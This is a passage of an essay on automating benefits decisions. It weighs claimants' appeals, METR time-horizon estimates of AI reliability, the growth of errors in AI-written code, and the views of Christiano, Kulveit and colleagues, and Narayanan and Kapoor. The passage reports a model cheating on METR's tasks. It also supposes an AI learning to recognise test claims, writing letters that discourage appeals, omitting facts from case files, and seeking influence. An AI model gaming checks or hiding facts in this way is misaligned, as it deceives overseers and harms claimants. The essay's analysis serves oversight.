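London's argument is therefore a good reason to let the agency use an accurate system, but not to let it refuse people without saying why. The agency hardly has to choose between accuracy and explanation, because the regulation is a set of rules and a program can record which ones it applied. The two conflict more when a system is much more accurate than any that people can understand. Even then, a patient can refuse a treatment she distrusts, but a claimant can't take her claim to another agency.

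### One claimant's appeal

Suppose the weekly income limit is £200, and the claimant earns £150 and receives £80 in rent from a lodger. The system counts the rent as income and refuses her claim. She learns from the letter only that her household income is over the limit and that she has a month to appeal.

A claimant who has been refused a benefit asks for the figures and learns that the agency has put her income at £230, including her lodger's rent. At her request, the agency runs the claim again without the rent, and the system awards her the benefit. She finds the clause that exempts lodgers' rent and asks a caseworker to reconsider. The caseworker sees the file but not the system's answer, and refuses the claim too, because the office manual contains the same misreading of the clause.

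The claimant appeals to an independent tribunal that charges no fee. The judge reads the clause and orders the agency to pay her. It has taken 14 weeks, during which she has borrowed from her sister. She did not need an expert or the code, because the agency disclosed the figures and nobody disputed them. If the agency had insisted that the lodger paid £80 for something other than rent, she would have needed evidence from the lodger rather than a programmer.

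The tribunal's order covers only her claim. Suppose the same defect led to 3,000 wrongful refusals that year and 3% of those claimants appealed. Even if all 90 won, the other 2,910 would remain unpaid, and most would have missed the one-month deadline before anyone found the defect. So whenever a claimant wins because of a fault in the system, the law should require the agency to find and reopen similar cases without waiting for an appeal.

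If human caseworkers had made the decisions, that search would mean rereading many files. But if the agency has kept the data and the program version for each decision, it can correct the rule, rerun the year's refusals, and list the 3,000 by the end of the day. Someone must have the authority to make the agency do this, since every name on the list will cost it money.

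## Projecting error rates and auditability to later systems

The evidence so far concerns existing systems, but AI companies release new models every few months. If the invented benefits agency signs a ten-year contract for its software, models that nobody has tested yet will write most of the code it runs in the final year. (The agency's figures below are also invented.) AI has become much more capable in a short time, but the best-known measure of capability only partly supports the conclusion that its error rate is falling just as fast.

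### METR's time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon is not the time an agent spends working.

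In the original data, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, it estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

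### From half of tasks to 99% of them

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate horizons for higher success rates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through the first hour and then the second. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

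2^(−*t*/*H*),

and the longest task it can complete with probability *p* is *H* × log₂(1/*p*).

With *H* = 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about five hours, the 99% horizon about 14 minutes and the 99.9% horizon about 83 seconds. Suppose a language model with these horizons decided the agency's claims directly. If each claim would take a caseworker 40 minutes and claims were like METR's tasks, the model would get about 2.8% of them wrong, compared with 4% for the staff and 1% for the agency's current system.

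The formula also implies that a longer horizon need not mean fewer errors. If the horizon grows from one hour to 16, success on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 96%. But if managers then assign 16-hour tasks, half of those tasks will fail, as half of the one-hour tasks did before.

### Testing the constant failure rate

Ord's formula implies that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for three Claude models.

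| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |

The first two rows come from METR's original suite and the third from the enlarged one. The formula worked fairly well for the oldest model but greatly overestimated the newer ones' reliability on shorter tasks.

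Some of that gap may come from METR's method. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also reads the 80% horizon off the same curve instead of measuring it separately, and a few failures on very easy tasks can tilt the whole curve. In a note on these statistical choices, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the assumed performance was strictly better. The version of the curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times, puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 0.19 of its 50% horizon, still well short of 0.32.

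Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, *k*, to the formula:

2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*).

If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute seems to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* = 0.6 and *H* = 16 hours, the 99% horizon drops from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", which seems right given how much two reasonable curves differ.

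The risk may only appear to fall because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of four hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours. An agent would complete 72% of four-hour tasks and 41% of 16-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 72% at four hours would give only 26% at 16 hours, so the agent seems to get more reliable as it works, although its risk never changes within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can never rule out this explanation. Repeated attempts at the same task can help, and Zhao found no evidence in them that the risk falls. For five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise. But those results depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, such as that repeated attempts fail independently.

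It matters to an auditor that an AI tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take roughly two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been a separate draw from the fitted curve. An AI that misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it again when someone asks it to start over.

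### How far the trend can be trusted

One of METR's researchers, listing the measure's limitations in January, wrote that estimating 99% horizons requires about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths (METR, 2026). The rule of three gives the same number for ruling out a 1% failure rate. The scoring would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Horizons also vary by subject, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program, whereas a benefits claim may depend on a phone call to a landlord.

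The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR expects 99% horizons to grow about as fast as the ones it can measure. If they do, and the doubling time stays at 131 days, Ord's original formula implies that the 99% horizon will reach any given length a little over two years after the 50% horizon does. With *k* = 0.6, the delay is more than three and a half years.

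Nobody knows whether the doubling will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit steady exponential growth and accelerating growth equally well. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so models could move through that range easily. Among longer tasks, there might be another range where difficulty barely changes, or one where it rises sharply.

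AI performance on work inside companies may also be improving more slowly than scores on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks to argue that the 80% horizon on them grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, but these data are closer to what the agency needs to know, because the tasks came from people who wanted the work done.

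### Errors that get past the checks

An obvious failure on one of METR's tasks, such as a program that doesn't start, may be harmless, because an error reaches a claimant only when every check has missed it. Suppose an AI retries a task until its code passes a check that accepts all correct code and 10% of wrong code. If half of the attempts are correct, about 9% of the accepted programs will be wrong (0.05/0.55). If 90% are correct, about 1% will be wrong, and if only 10% are correct, 47% will be. So if an agency uses the same check on harder tasks, where fewer attempts are correct, a larger share of the code it accepts will be wrong.

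The total number of errors also depends on how much code there is:

escaped errors = volume × defect density × share missed.

Suppose AI writes 100,000 lines a year for the agency, with ten defects per thousand lines, and the checks miss 10% of them. Of the 1,000 defects, 100 escape. Later, a better model writes 1,000,000 lines a year with half as many defects per line, and better checks miss only 5%. Of the 5,000 defects, 250 escape. The number of escaped defects has risen 2.5 times, although each line is a quarter as likely to contain an escaped defect. The number would have fallen only if the volume of code had grown less than fourfold.

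The supplier could truthfully report a fourfold reduction in the error rate, and a critic a 2.5-fold increase in the number of escaped errors. Which figure matters depends on what the extra code is for. If it runs nine other agencies of the same size, each agency has 25 escaped errors instead of 100. If all the code processes the same million claims, claimants are probably worse off.

This example assumes that the checks improve as the volume grows. If the agency relied on the same human readers, who could read only 100,000 lines a year and missed 10% of the defects in them, they would find 450 of the 5,000 defects and 4,550 would escape.

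A tenfold rise in volume is plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation in which employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates were informal, and productivity is not the same as lines of code, but measured output had already doubled at the software firm studied by He and colleagues.

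### Reasons to expect fewer errors, and more

Optimists expect tests and proofs to become so easy to produce that programmers will use them everywhere. There is good evidence for part of this, since AI has already tested and proved code in projects such as lean-zip, and proof clearly reduced errors in CompCert. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to decide what "available for work" should mean.

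AI reviewers don't get tired, and they have found defects in Firefox that people overlooked. But nobody knows how many defects they miss in large programs that AI wrote.

Another advantage is that a correction reaches every copy of a program at once. If the agency fixes its lodger rule, the program applies the fix to every later claim, whereas some caseworkers would overlook a memo announcing the change. But new faults spread just as quickly, and a model that rewrites 5% of the code each week may reintroduce an old one unless the agency keeps a test for it.

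The pessimistic case depends on AI systems being given larger tasks. METR's data strongly support its first premise, that success falls as tasks get longer. There is some evidence that people hand over bigger jobs when they can, such as the translation of the whole of Bun. The claim that programs will grow more complex is more speculative. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that could interfere with one another, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Most pairs never interact, and good programmers keep parts separate so that they can't. The worry is that nobody will bother to keep programs small when code takes almost no effort to write, but no study has yet measured whether the parts of AI-written systems become more interdependent over the years.

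The last worry is that developers will train models to satisfy the checks instead of the people who wrote them. This has happened in tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR caught these attempts, but its figure can't include any it missed. A model that writes the agency's software could likewise learn to recognise the 400 test claims and handle only those correctly.

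The error rate for a fixed task, such as deciding a standard claim under an unchanged regulation, will probably keep falling. There is much less reason to expect the total number of errors to fall, because that also depends on how much more work people give to machines.

### Whether outsiders will be able to keep up

A falling error rate could make audits take more work. METR's note on limitations says that when an AI needs half as many human interventions, the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more labour to fix. If the agency's escaped defects fell from 100 a year to 50, but tracing each one took 40 hours instead of ten, its auditors would need 2,000 hours a year instead of 1,000.

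The auditors will also need good judgement, which may be improving more slowly in AI than other skills. On 20 November, METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is similar to deciding which claims to test in an audit. If models improve faster at writing code than at judging what to check, people will have to judge what to check in a growing amount of code.

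Auditors may also have less time to examine each model. METR's investigation found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Wiener's condition for avoiding disaster was that human understanding keep pace with the machine's performance, and this is harder to meet if each model goes out of date sooner.

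### Christiano and the trouble with measures

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure, but not equally better at achieving goals they can't. In policing, one of his examples, it is easier to reduce complaints and make people feel safe than to prevent crime, and a powerful enough system could do the first by hiding the police's failures. At first people would notice and adjust the measures, but in time the systems and the adjustments would become too complicated for anyone to tell whether things were really going well.

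The benefits agency might reward its supplier for reducing successful appeals. The supplier's AI could reduce them by deciding more claims correctly, or by writing refusal letters that discourage people from appealing.

One reply is that institutions have long dealt with gamed measures, and that a secret random sample is hard to game. If caseworkers decide 3,000 claims again, a discouraging letter makes no difference to the result. This is a good defence as long as the caseworkers have independent information. But if the AI also conducts the interviews and writes the case file, it could leave out the fact that entitled the claimant to an award, and the caseworkers would approve the refusal. To catch such omissions, they would have to ring some of the claimants themselves.

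In Christiano's second scenario, training might produce systems that seek influence because doing so helps them score well, and that behave acceptably until a crisis, when many of them fail together. The evidence for this scenario is much weaker. The Indian Express mentions several hacking incidents in 2026 in which AI agents were the attackers, but an agent can do that kind of damage without any lasting aim to gain influence. The agency should still prepare for many systems to fail at once, since an ordinary fault they share could also cause that.

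### Kulveit and colleagues on losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they rely on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of that work, these institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if the AI makes no errors and does not seek power. People may keep their formal rights, but companies that depend on AI could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would weaken those rights further.

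Any of the thousands of caseworkers at a large agency may object to a cruel rule, refuse to apply it or talk to a newspaper. If the agency replaces them with software that makes a quarter as many errors, claimants get more accurate decisions but lose those potential allies. A later government could then shorten the deadline for appeals with less resistance.

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is that states already support many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners, for example, do well in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that no democracy has yet existed in which hardly anyone's work mattered. That is true, but the lack of a precedent also means there is no direct evidence for the prediction. Their argument is a good reason to protect appeal rights in law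 before automation, while the people affected still have bargaining power, but it is hard to say how likely the predicted outcome is.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's contrary view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect none of this to happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish new methods from useful applications, and both from widespread adoption, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that people can control a machine without understanding every step it takes. Organisations can limit its access, monitor it, build in fail-safes and audit it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such tasks to make up a growing share of human work. They think companies that control their AI badly will tend to fail, and give the example of self-driving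 cars, where Waymo has outlasted less careful competitors.

The mammography trial fits this view because radiologists still read every image. Naam's account of slow progress on real tasks fits it too. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by METR's latest finding that models fall short on open-ended work.

Software development is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. At the firm He and colleagues studied, AI spread and human review declined in about a year, not decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that most mistakes in a company's code are easy to reverse, which would explain the fast adoption. But the benefits agency also relies on code, so if programmers adopt AI quickly, AI can enter a cautious agency through an ordinary software update without anyone deciding to automate anything new.

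Narayanan and Kapoor's point about bad companies failing is strongest when customers can leave. Passengers can avoid a dangerous taxi, but claimants have only one benefits agency, and the Post Office kept Horizon for many years after subpostmasters began to complain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation is necessary where competition doesn't reward safety, so these cases mostly fit their view, but it will come true only if that regulation is in place.

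### What would tell these views apart

The three accounts predict different things that people could observe within a few years.

| | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Scores on known tests rise, but secret random audits find as many wrong decisions as before | Audits that use independent information improve as fast as the test scores |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Governments that automate most also cut appeal rights and audit budgets, even when the systems work well | Those rights and budgets survive after most of the staff have gone |
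| Narayanan and Kapoor | Years pass before agencies use a new model for serious decisions, and careless suppliers lose contracts | Agencies adopt new models within weeks, and suppliers with bad records keep winning business |

Several of these projections could be true at once. For example, agencies might adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect and still end up rewarding it for the wrong things.

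Most of the signs are also changes over time, so nobody can recognise them without earlier figures. The benefits agency should therefore use a random sample to measure its wrongful refusals, and record the share of refused claimants who appeal, while it still has caseworkers. It could also switch the system off for a day each year and record how many claims the staff can decide without it.
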